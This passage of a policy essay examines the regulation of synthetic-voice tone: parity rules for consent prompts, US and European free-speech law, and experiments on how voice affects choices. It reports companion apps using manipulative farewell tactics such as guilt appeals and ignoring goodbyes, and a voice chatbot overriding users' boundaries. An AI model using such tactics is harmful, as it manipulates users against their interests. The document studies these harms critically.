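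Regulators' priorities explain more. Between August and September 2025, the FDA's standards stayed the same and drug companies were just as easy to identify, but the president issued an instruction. Priorities also reflect how serious the harm is. A false alert could lead people to ignore a tornado warning, while a loud commercial annoys them. The design of a rule also matters. The FCC can treat one misuse of an alert tone as a violation, but it waits for many complaints before acting on loudness.

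Measurable limits may do more to help companies comply than to help regulators punish violations. A station can install equipment that corrects loudness automatically, and the early fall in complaints suggests that many did. No equipment could check whether a drug company's narrator sounds neutral. The software that produces a synthetic voice could also check it against a numerical limit before the user hears anything.

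### Equal pace and loudness for "Accept" and "Decline"

In the consent prompt of the fourth test case, the voice assistant hurries "Decline" and says "Accept" at the usual pace. A parity rule for such prompts might read:

> A voice product that offers a user a choice must speak every option at the same pace and loudness. Pace may differ by no more than 5%, and loudness by no more than 1 decibel.

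Pace needs a definition because some words naturally take longer to say than others. One way to define it is to compare each word with a neutral reading by the same voice, in the same sentence. If d is the word's duration in the prompt and n its duration in the neutral reading, the ratio d/n shows how far the designer has stretched or compressed it. Suppose neutral readings take 500 milliseconds for "Decline" and 520 for "Accept". If the prompt speaks "Decline" 20% faster than normal, the word lasts 417 milliseconds and its ratio is 417/500, or 0.83. "Accept", spoken at normal speed, has a ratio of 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.83, well outside the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05.

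The 5% tolerance is an illustration, but it can't be much tighter. The synthesiser that Leschanowsky and colleagues used adjusts speech in slices of about 12 milliseconds, and one slice is more than 2% of a 500-millisecond word. Loudness is hard to measure for a single word because the broadcast meter works in blocks of 400 milliseconds, which suits a commercial but gives only one or two readings per word. A regulator would have to apply the formula to each word separately.

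Random variation in generative speech also makes a single recording unreliable. Suppose the duration of each word varies independently from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4%. The percentage difference between the two words then has a standard deviation of about 5.7%, so an honest prompt would fail the 5% test more than a third of the time. Averaging over 20 readings reduces that figure to about 1.3%, so an honest prompt would almost never fail, while the hurried "Decline" would still be obvious. An inspector should therefore test a batch of recordings. These should come from real users' sessions, since a company could hurry the word for only those users who seem likely to refuse.

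The table applies the draft rule to several versions of the prompt. The figures are invented.

| Version of the prompt | Pace of "Decline" relative to "Accept" | Difference in loudness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Decline" spoken 20% faster | 0.83 | 0 decibels | Breach |
| "Accept" spoken more loudly | 1.00 | 3 decibels | Breach |
| "Accept" spoken at a higher pitch | 1.00 | 0 decibels | Allowed |
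| Half-second pause before "Accept" | 1.00 | 0 decibels | Allowed |
| "Accept" sounds cheerful, "Decline" disappointed | 1.00 | 0 decibels | Allowed |
| "Accept" begins loudly and ends softly | 1.00 | 0 decibels | Allowed |
| "Decline" slowed for a user who misheard it | 1.25 | 0 decibels | Breach |

The rule catches the trick in the test case but misses four others. Saying "Decline" in a disappointed tone is probably the most troubling, because it puts emotional pressure on the user while both words remain equally clear. Saying "Accept" with a loud first syllable is a small-scale version of the advertisers' averaging trick. A designer could also keep the delivery the same and change the words, for example by offering "Accept" or "Decline and lose your progress", which a form-based rule would not cover.

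The rule should allow the case in the last row, and a regulator could do this by adapting the FDA's comparative standard. It could require "Decline" to be at least as slow and as loud as "Accept", within the same tolerances, rather than requiring the two to be equal. The company wants people to hear "Accept", so it will make that option clear without any rule. This one-sided version works for consent to data use, where refusing is clearly the more protective choice. It would be harder to apply to a choice between two insurance policies.

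The alert rule offers a model for regulating pitch, pauses and a disappointed tone. Its fixed frequencies identify the clear cases, and its average listener test covers imitations. A parity rule could likewise make breaking the limits on pace or loudness an automatic breach, and prohibit any other delivery that an average listener would hear as favouring one option. Listeners would still miss some subtle tricks, and experiments would have to test whether those tricks change anyone's choice.

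Neither version would help the man whose companion app sounds hurt when he says goodnight, because a parity rule compares two options in the same prompt and the app gives him only one reply. A regulator could compare that reply with the app's other goodnights, but a quieter or slower voice at bedtime might simply be considerate.

A parity rule would be hard to enforce through complaints. Viewers know when a commercial is too loud, but few people will suspect that a voice assistant hurried one word. A regulator would have to require companies to keep samples of their prompts, then inspect those samples without waiting for complaints. The companies are easy to find and the test is easy to run, so the main obstacle would be getting a regulator to care, as it has been with the loudness rule.

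## When a rule on delivery is also a rule on speech

A company that wanted to keep rushing the word "Decline" could challenge a parity rule in court. In the United States, it would invoke the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the outcome would depend largely on whether the judge classified the rule as content-neutral or content-based. A speech restriction is content-neutral if the government can justify it without reference to what anyone says. Courts often uphold content-neutral restrictions but rarely uphold content-based ones.

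### Two levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment is mainly meant to keep officials from suppressing opinions they dislike. A ban on leaflets about taxes would help them do that much more effectively than a ban on all leaflets in a hospital corridor, which would also stop the government's supporters and would leave its critics free to hand out leaflets in the street.

To defend a content-based law, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law faces a gentler test, usually called intermediate scrutiny. It must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave speakers ample other ways to communicate. Under this test, a narrowly tailored law need not be the least restrictive option, but it can't burden substantially more speech than necessary. *State and Regulatory Agency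 Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* (2025), a law review note, cites *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Supreme Court accepted that 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics were content-neutral but struck them down because they kept out too many harmless people.

The Court had dealt with amplified sound much earlier, in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949). Trenton, New Jersey, had banned sound trucks that made "loud and raucous" noises in its streets, and a court had convicted Charles Kovacs, who had used one to comment on a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for three of the five, reasoned that people in their homes can't refuse a loudspeaker the way a passer-by can refuse a pamphlet. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the ban less neutral than it looked, since it favoured people who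 could get their views into newspapers or onto the radio over people who could afford only a truck.

*Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) came closer to the question of how a performance should sound. After complaints about noise from a bandshell in Central Park, and about poor sound at some events, New York City required performers to use its sound equipment and technician. Rock Against Racism, which held a yearly concert at the bandshell, argued that whoever controls the mixing desk controls the music. The Court upheld the rule, six to three, because the city's reasons were unrelated to any message and the technician in practice followed the performers' wishes about the mix. But Justice Anthony Kennedy added for the majority that a city imposing its own taste in sound mix on performers would raise serious First Amendment concerns. *Ward* therefore gives more support to limits on how loud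 a synthetic voice is than to limits on how sad it sounds.

### Recorded voices in court

The robocall cases come close to a natural experiment because legislatures restricted the same technology for similar reasons, and their laws differed mainly in what they exempted.

*Moser v. FCC* (1995) concerned the TCPA's ban on recorded calls to homes. Businesses that used such calls won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It found the statute content-neutral because Congress had not required the FCC to treat commercial and noncommercial calls differently. The FCC had exempted some noncommercial calls, but the challengers had attacked only the statute. The ban passed intermediate scrutiny because Congress had evidence that people objected to automated calls in particular, and because callers could still make live calls, get consent first or have a live person introduce the recording.

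Indiana's law had more exceptions in its own text, such as those letting schools send recorded messages to parents and businesses send them to current customers. Patriotic Veterans, a nonprofit that wanted to send recorded political messages, argued that these exceptions made the law content-based. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017). Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that the exceptions depended on the relationship between the caller and the person called, which usually implied consent, not on what the caller said.

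South Carolina restricted recorded calls only if they were sales calls or "of a political nature", so a recorded sermon would have been lawful. Police arrested Robert Cahaly, a Republican political consultant, over recorded calls made during the 2010 campaign, and he sued after prosecutors dropped the charges. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015) the Fourth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. The court found that the state could have limited calling hours, required callers to identify themselves or relied on do-not-call lists. The law also allowed unlimited recorded calls on every other subject, which are just as intrusive.

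Congress made a similar mistake in 2015, when it exempted calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government from its ban on robocalls to mobiles. Four political organisations sued, arguing that the exception made the whole ban unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc* (2020), six Supreme Court justices found the exception unconstitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that a robocall asking people to pay a government debt was legal while one asking for a campaign donation was not, which he called "about as content-based as it gets". Seven justices agreed to remove the exception and leave the rest of the ban in place, so the organisations still couldn't make their calls.

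Justice Neil Gorsuch thought that striking down only the exception gave the plaintiffs no remedy, and he would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against them. He also doubted that Congress still cared much about privacy, since the exception for collecting government-backed debt covered an enormous number of calls. The government was guaranteeing more than $150 billion in student loans alone, owed by over seven million people. Kavanaugh replied that the remaining ban still prevented tens of millions of robocalls a day. Gorsuch had the stronger argument about the size of the exception, but his remedy would in effect have let every robocaller call mobiles because Congress had favoured one group of them.

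The comparison between these cases is flawed because the law changed partway through. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if its text singles out a subject, even if lawmakers had an innocent motive. *Moser* came 20 years before that decision and *Cahaly* a few weeks after it. But Indiana's law survived under the stricter approach, so the exemptions still seem to explain the results.

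### What an exemption does to a rule

An official enforcing a plain ban on recorded calls has to know how the caller made the call and whether the person called had agreed to it. If the law exempts calls about certain subjects, the official also has to listen to the message, and the legislature has decided which subjects deserve an exemption.

The exemption also weakens the reason for the ban. In *Barr*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied only intermediate scrutiny but still rejected the exemption for government-backed debt, because the government could not explain why a call about that debt was any less intrusive than a call about a private one.

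Some exemptions that depend on the message survive. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a city could treat signs advertising something on the same premises differently from signs advertising something elsewhere without making its rule content-based. An inspector had to read a sign to know which it was, but the rule did not single out any topic. The TCPA's exception for emergency calls is harder to explain this way, since it depends on what the call is for, yet no justice in *Barr* treated it as a flaw. The FCC's exemptions for parcel notices and some health care calls also went unchallenged there. A political exemption like the one Club for Growth wants would give a future challenger a much stronger case.

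Lawmakers who restricted expressive AI speech would also want exemptions, for instance for audiobooks, films and people who have lost their own voices. An exemption for anyone who has agreed to hear such a voice would be fairly safe. One for patients who use synthetic voices would probably be safe too, because it depends on who is speaking and why they need the software. But Kavanaugh warned that a distinction between speakers isn't automatically neutral. An exemption for news or satire would be riskier.

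California's 2024 law on election deepfakes shows the risk of naming a subject in a rule. It restricted deceptive digital media that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said. The lawsuit against it, *Kohls v. Bonta*, centred on a parody video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire", as Stewart and Littau (2025) describe in *The Right to Lie with AI?*. A federal judge blocked the law, holding that it was content-based because it targeted speech about elections. *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* argues that the judge was wrong, since such laws restrict only the manner of speaking, and *McCullen* allows a neutral law to affect some subjects more than others. But the buffer zone in *McCullen* kept people out whatever they had to say, while applying the California law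 meant working out what a video showed a candidate saying. A rule against cloning anyone's voice without permission, on any subject, would be easier to defend. It would also cover the call to the father in the third test case, though the swindler there has no First Amendment defence anyway, because the Constitution doesn't protect fraud.

### Whether tone is content

The telephone rule and a loudness cap both ignore emotion. Suppose instead that a state forbade companies to use synthetic voices that express distress to their customers. The argument that this law is content-neutral goes as follows:

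1. A speech restriction is content-neutral if it does not single out a subject or viewpoint and the government can justify it without reference to the message.
2. The tone of a synthetic voice is separate from its words, because software can speak the same sentence in a flat, cheerful or hurt voice.
3. The message of a sentence lies in its words, so a limit on tone leaves a company free to communicate any message.
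4. The state wants to protect listeners from pressure, and would want to do so whatever the voice was talking about.
5. The limit is therefore content-neutral and needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

The legal definition of neutrality is settled, and Wang and colleagues' method for adding emotion to generated speech shows that software can change the tone without changing the words. But the claim that the message lies in the words is problematic.

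In 1968 Paul Cohen wore a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace. California argued that it was punishing his choice of language, not his opinion of the draft. The words "I oppose conscription" would have expressed the same opinion, but not his anger. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that people often choose words "as much for their emotive as their cognitive force" and that the Constitution protects both.

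The objection applies even more strongly to tone of voice. "I'm fine" said in a frustrated voice means the speaker is not fine. When the companion app says goodnight in a hurt voice, it conveys something like "you're letting me down", and that message is what the state wants to stop the man from hearing.

*Cohen* also raises a problem with the state's reason for the law. The Supreme Court said in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), and repeated in *McCullen*, that a law is not content-neutral if it is concerned with how listeners react to speech. A sound truck keeps people awake even if they don't understand a word, while a hurt voice puts pressure only on someone who understands it as hurt. A law meant to prevent that pressure may therefore not be content-neutral.

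Defenders of the law have several replies, one of which comes from *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). That case upheld the FCC's power to act against a radio station for playing a comedian's profane monologue in the afternoon. Three justices said that a ban on indecent language mainly affects the form of serious communication, because speakers can nearly always put the same thought more politely. Likewise, the companion app could say "I'm sad that you're going" in a neutral voice, and the pressure would at least appear in a transcript. However, only three justices took this view, and Harlan's point was that the polite version loses something.

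Another reply is that Cohen was really angry, while the app isn't really hurt. That can't be enough by itself, because the First Amendment protects films in which actors fake distress. The reply works better as an argument about deception, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech and a company that fakes distress to keep a customer may be misleading him. But a user who knows he's talking to software may not be deceived, so a state that relied on this argument would have to show that a particular voice misled people. The resulting rule would be narrower than a limit on tone.

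The setting also matters. Harlan noted that people in the courthouse could look away from the jacket. The woman with the flooded house, like Trenton's residents, hears an uninvited voice in her home, and it is being used to sell her something. Courts generally apply only intermediate scrutiny to rules on advertising, even content-based ones, so a limit on a sales agent's feigned sympathy might survive. The man with the companion app opened it himself and can close it. The conversation is the product he wanted, which makes it more like a novel or a video game than an advertisement.

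Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion in *Barr* would give legislators more room to regulate. He would have kept the debt exception because regulating debt collection has little to do with public debate, and he warned that ordinary rules about drug labels and securities forms also depend on content. Kavanaugh answered that the decision left ordinary economic regulation alone, but he didn't say where that category ends. A court could plausibly place consumer protection for companion apps inside or outside it.

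A legislature could also avoid the dispute by regulating sound without mentioning emotion. The parity rule is the best example. It is justified by the need for users to hear both options equally clearly, and an inspector can apply it without deciding what the voice expresses. This method works less well for distress. Sad voices tend to be quiet, so a state might set a minimum volume for goodbyes, but that would also prohibit every voice kept quiet out of consideration at bedtime. The only reason for such a limit would be to make voices sound less sad, so a judge could still treat it as content-based under *Reed*, which requires courts to consider a law's justification as well as its text.

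### Whether AI output is speech at all

If the output of an AI system isn't speech, a state can regulate its tone much as it regulates the brakes on a car. American courts have not settled whether it is speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had talked for months with a character on Character.AI, a chatbot service built on a large language model (LLM). The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, comparing chatbots with other media that the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway replied that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

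According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, the judge said only that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated this as a ruling that the output is not speech. The judge also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so the First Amendment remained at issue in the case.

Much of the argument was about human intent. The mother's lawyers cited a case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which a court had joked that he could assert his own free speech rights. The company called the comparison "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a supporting brief that chatbots produce text by statistical methods, without any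 human intending to express something. The free speech group FIRE took the other side. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged a prompt appeal and objected to the judge's reliance on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a platform's decisions remain protected expression once it leaves them to an AI. The parties settled in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed the order.

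The claim that nobody intends what a synthetic voice expresses is weakest when its tone is engineered. If a product manager writes an instruction to make the voice sound wounded when users leave, a person has chosen both the emotion and its effect. That instruction would be the company's best evidence that the tone is its own expression, but also the plaintiff's best evidence that the company designed the app to manipulate people.

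Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, objects to the no-speech position on practical grounds. If only human expression is protected, someone has to tell human words from machine ones, and no tool can do that reliably. The easiest substitute would be to make people prove who they are before they speak. She concedes that this problem does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider, as it would for most companion apps. But software also reads out words that people have written. A sentence that a woman with motor neurone disease types for her synthetic voice is her speech, and a campaign's recorded script is the campaign's. The no-speech position would therefore help a regulator mainly with systems that compose their own replies.

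Branum argues that courts should ask whose rights a law burdens, including those of users and developers, and then whether the burden is justified. Lyons (2026) goes further in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, arguing that many chatbot outputs are plainly protected.

Other courts have decided cases without settling the question. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group, as the ABA Journal reported. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in his defamation suit. One of her grounds was that Walters could not show negligence or "actual malice", which the First Amendment requires in suits by public figures. *The Listener's First Amendment* therefore reads the decision as treating the output like a publisher's speech. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over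 false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on another contested First Amendment defence, in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). On that reasoning, a voice that simply matched a user's mood might not be speech either. The hurt goodnight is different because it reflects the company's interest in keeping the man talking, not anything he asked for.

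### Article 10

European law applies a different test to the same goodnight. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the UK, protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". A state may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves one of the aims listed there, such as protecting health or the rights of others, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have decided whether Article 10 protects AI output. A comment on the Garcia order in Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that American scholars had so far dominated the debate on that question.

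Harlan's point would be uncontroversial in Strasbourg, where the court has long held that Article 10 protects the form in which people convey ideas as well as their substance. But the point matters less there, because a rule on content does not automatically face a strict test. The court generally gives states more room to restrict commercial speech than political speech, but it sometimes allows restrictions on political speech too. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, partly because of the immediate and powerful effect of broadcasting. An American court would almost certainly have struck down that ban as content-based.

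A European government could therefore openly justify a limit on voices that sound hurt when saying goodnight by pointing to their effect on lonely people. It would need evidence of that effect and a definition of "hurt" clear enough for developers to know in advance which voices the law forbids.

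## Whether tone of voice changes what listeners do

A government can justify limiting hurt-sounding voices by their effect on lonely users only if that effect exists. Similarly, a rule requiring "Accept" and "Decline" to be spoken in the same tone would burden designers without benefit if tone didn't affect people's choices.

Few experiments on synthetic voices isolate the effect of tone. To do that, researchers have to keep the words identical, assign voices at random and record what listeners do, preferably when something is at stake. Many experiments change the words along with the voice. Others compare speech with text, which is little help in judging whether a sympathetic voice works better than a flat one.

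### Choosing what to buy or believe

The largest reported effects come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, a small study in China. Its 36 participants, whose average age was 22.6, shopped on a mock website and picked answers to factual questions. A synthetic female voice spoke Mandarin in a neutral style or in one of five others: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. Each of the five came in normal and exaggerated versions.

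Listeners chose the product that the researchers wanted to promote 2.9% of the time when the neutral voice presented it, 35.3% with the authoritative voice, and 61.7% with an exaggerated version of the authoritative voice. The study reports the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%. The three percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34, so the size of that increase seems to depend on a single choice in the baseline, though a rise from 1 to 21 is still far too large to be chance. The authoritative voice also raised the share of people who chose a false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the emotional voice had a similar effect.

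The effects were much smaller when participants rated their willingness to buy on a seven-point scale. An emotional voice raised the average from 3.12 to 3.76. An urgent voice raised it from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated urgent voice lowered it to 3.24. One participant said of the urgency, "when it became too intense, I developed a sense of resistance". With factual questions, the friendly and urgent voices made people trust the answers less.

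This study is better evidence that voice can matter than of how much it matters. Participants spent no money, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The researchers also adjusted the wording slightly to suit each voice, so the study did not fully separate the effect of tone from that of wording.

The names of the styles were also a poor guide to how the recordings sounded. The normal friendly voice had a lower average pitch than the neutral one (225 hertz against 248), although the design called for a higher pitch. The exaggerated urgent voice was about 6 decibels quieter than the neutral voice, so a cap on loudness would not have caught it. Participants could still identify the styles 76% of the time when asked afterwards. The voices had influenced them even though, unlike the audience for a subliminal message, they could hear the difference.

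Companies can test voices on real customers. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 calls made by sales chatbots. Gentle and stern voices both outperformed coquettish ones. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The best voice depended on the customer's gender, the product's price, the city's size or status, and whether the call came on a weekday.

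These experiments are the best evidence on the insurance call in the first test case. They suggest that an insurer could find out which tone works on which customers and use it. But they compare expressive tones only with one another, so they don't show how many sales an insurer would lose by using a flat voice. They also don't give legislators an obvious tone to ban, because an insurer barred from sounding sympathetic might do just as well by sounding stern.

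### Hurrying one word

The experiment behind the consent prompt in the fourth test case had a more surprising result than the case suggests. Leschanowsky and colleagues played 594 people in Britain a permission request from an imaginary fitness app, which they accepted or declined by pressing a button. The voice spoke "Accept" and "Decline" at the normal pace, sped up "Decline" by 20%, or sped up "Accept" by 20%. The researchers expected the slower word to stand out, so that speeding up "Decline" would raise acceptance and speeding up "Accept" would lower it.

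They also varied what the app asked for. The mildest request was for the user's fitness goals and gender, which the app would delete after the interaction. The most intrusive was for medical history, which the app would share worldwide and keep for ten years.

| Delivery of the prompt | Accepted mild request | Accepted medium request | Accepted intrusive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words at normal pace | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
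| "Decline" 20% faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" 20% faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

Acceptance was slightly higher at every level when "Decline" was hurried, as predicted, but it was also higher for two of the three requests when "Accept" was hurried. None of the differences between deliveries was statistically significant within a level. The researchers found a small shift towards accepting (p = 0.047) only when they combined the two hurried versions and compared them with the normal prompt. They had not planned that comparison and advise caution about it.

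If the shift is real, the most likely explanation is the researchers' own, that two options spoken at the same pace may prompt some reflection, while an uneven prompt sends people back to their habits, and many people habitually accept. This would matter for drafting a parity rule. A rule that only requires "Decline" to be at least as slow as "Accept" would let a company hurry "Accept", and the prompt with a hurried "Accept" had the highest acceptance for the mild and medium requests. A rule requiring equal pace would prevent companies from hurrying either option.

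What was requested affected acceptance far more than how fast a word was spoken. With the normal prompt, acceptance fell by 62 percentage points between the mildest and the most intrusive request. A regulator who wanted fewer people to give away their medical history would probably achieve more by limiting what apps may ask for than by regulating the pace of their voices.

People who heard a hurried word regretted their choice no more than those who heard the normal prompt. They also rated the pace of the words as no more important to their decision, so few would think to complain.

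### Persuading by voice and by text

Most experiments on persuasion by AI use typed conversations, including those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In *The Sound of Persuasion*, by contrast, 4,300 people spoke by telephone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, and researchers randomly gave them a voice that sounded male or female.

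The gender of the voice made no overall difference to how much people changed their views. Female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but male-sounding voices were not. The experiment was larger than the Mandarin study and, unlike that study, used live telephone calls, but it answers a narrower question. Neither voice was meant to sound more sympathetic or urgent than the other, so the result doesn't show that emotional tone is harmless. It does show that the effect of a voice can depend on what the voice is arguing for, which a rule based only on form would ignore.

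Studies that compare voice with text disagree. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used a typed or a spoken virtual assistant. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people found the typed assistant more human-like, which improved their attitude to the brand and their intention to buy. The spoken assistant took more effort to follow and could make people more alert to being persuaded. In a study of 343 people, Leschanowsky and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept a moderately intrusive permission request when they heard it than when they read it, but found no reliable difference for milder or more intrusive requests.

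*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports an experiment with the opposite result. In it, 212 people talked to an agent that recommended a camera. One version of its voice matched its prosody to what the listener already knew, stressing new information and passing quickly over what had already come up, as human speakers do. This voice gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and more personal.

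The quality of the synthetic speech may explain part of the disagreement. A voice that stresses the wrong words is tiring to follow, and people notice the sales pitch. If so, the advantage of speech should grow as the technology improves, and studies from 2022 may understate it. But a regulator couldn't easily remove that advantage without making speech harder to understand, because stress on new information also helps a listener follow directions or a safety warning.

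The best-controlled comparison of voices found no difference in their effects. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), by Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose the most likely of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice. The human-like voice breathed audibly and hesitated, while the machine-like voice was flat and lower in pitch. Both spoke the same words at the same loudness, and every participant heard both.

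People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The choice of voice did not significantly affect how often they switched, how confident they were or how long they took, even though they rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. The estimates are precise enough to make a large effect on confidence unlikely, but too imprecise to do the same for changes of diagnosis, because hardly anybody switched after the AI agreed. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, and 85% of them were under 35. Neither voice sounded hurt or pressed them to do anything, so the experiment tested human-likeness more than emotional pressure.

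Two experiments with typed chatbots show that the effect of warmth is uncertain even without a voice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide on a flood-defence budget for an invented city. An assistant then argued against the experts' advice. Everyone got the same arguments, but some people got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral. Warmth didn't affect how often they checked the answers, and few mentioned it. Emojis are a crude stand-in for a sympathetic voice, but neither study supports the assumption that more warmth always means more influence.

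### Four weeks with an expressive voice

It takes repeated conversations to show whether people come to depend on a voice, and the main evidence is a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

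People who used the engaging voice spent the most time, at 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The researchers then compared people who had spent similar amounts of time, adjusting for their starting scores. Both voice groups did better than the text group. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, the engaging voice group scored about 0.11 points lower than the text group, and the neutral voice group 0.07 lower. The differences in loneliness and problematic use were smaller still.

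Those time-adjusted comparisons are hard to use in an argument about regulation. The type of voice affected how long people talked, and longer use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people. If an engaging voice does harm partly by keeping people talking, adjusting for time removes that harm from the result. The adjusted figures show whether a minute of speech is worse than a minute of text, but a regulator needs to know the overall effect of giving an app an engaging voice.

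People spent only about 36 seconds a day longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, however. Among people who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot, the engaging voice led to less dependence than text did.

The advantages of voice faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. Heavy users of that voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text, which is evidence against assuming that a flat voice is the safe option. However, the researchers assigned the voices at random but not the amount of use, and some people may have talked longer because they were getting lonelier. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better than none.

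The neutral and engaging voices also differed in what they said, because the researchers created both with written instructions that changed the model's words as well as its intonation. Software classified 42.7% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, against 28.5% of the neutral voice's. The neutral voice more often failed to offer support when someone needed it. Its poorer results with heavy use could come from its colder wording or its intonation, and the trial can't separate the two.

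*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared about 400,000 real text and voice conversations from late 2024. Most signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support, appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations. But in the four-week trial, which randomly assigned participants to text or voice, text conversations contained the most emotion. People who want company probably choose voice, so a regulator who looked only at usage data would blame the voice for a difference that partly reflects who chose it.

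Conversations in ChatGPT's older voice mode, which read out written replies, also showed slightly more signs of emotion than those in the newer mode, which generated speech directly. The newer mode had only just launched, so users may not have been used to it yet.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a 28-day trial with the same design, points to another limit. Among people told to discuss personal topics, 43.1% of conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 9.6% among those free to discuss anything. A trial that assigns such conversations can show how they affect people, but it overstates how common they are among ordinary users. Companion apps are different because their users come for that kind of conversation.

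### Pleading at the goodbye

The clearest evidence on the man who says goodnight to his companion app concerns the app's words, not its tone. De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps and sorted their manipulative replies into six tactics. These included appealing to guilt, provoking the user's curiosity, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, pressing the user to answer a question, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

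The audit used a language model as the user, so it could measure how often apps sent pleading replies but not whether people stayed. The researchers tested that in separate experiments, in which about 3,300 American adults had controlled chats that ended with a manipulative or an ordinary farewell. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and some of those who stayed were arguing with the app.

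That last finding makes time spent on the app a less reliable measure of harm, because someone who stays another five minutes to tell the app off hasn't necessarily become dependent on it. The tactics could also lose the companies users, since people who noticed the manipulation said they were more likely to stop using the app.

Results from the MIT and OpenAI trial suggest that voice may make this problem worse. The classifying software flagged 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring a user's boundaries, for example by failing to recognise that someone needed space, compared with 3.2% for text. Fang and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the pace of spoken conversation, in which a system can cut people off before they finish a thought. If so, a designer could fix that part by changing how the system takes turns, without changing the voice's tone.

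None of these experiments tests the goodnight in the second case. A hurt tone would plausibly keep some people from leaving, since guilt appeals in text do so in the farewell experiments. But a tone is vaguer than a sentence, so some users would miss it and others might hear it as tiredness or affection.

### Outside the laboratory

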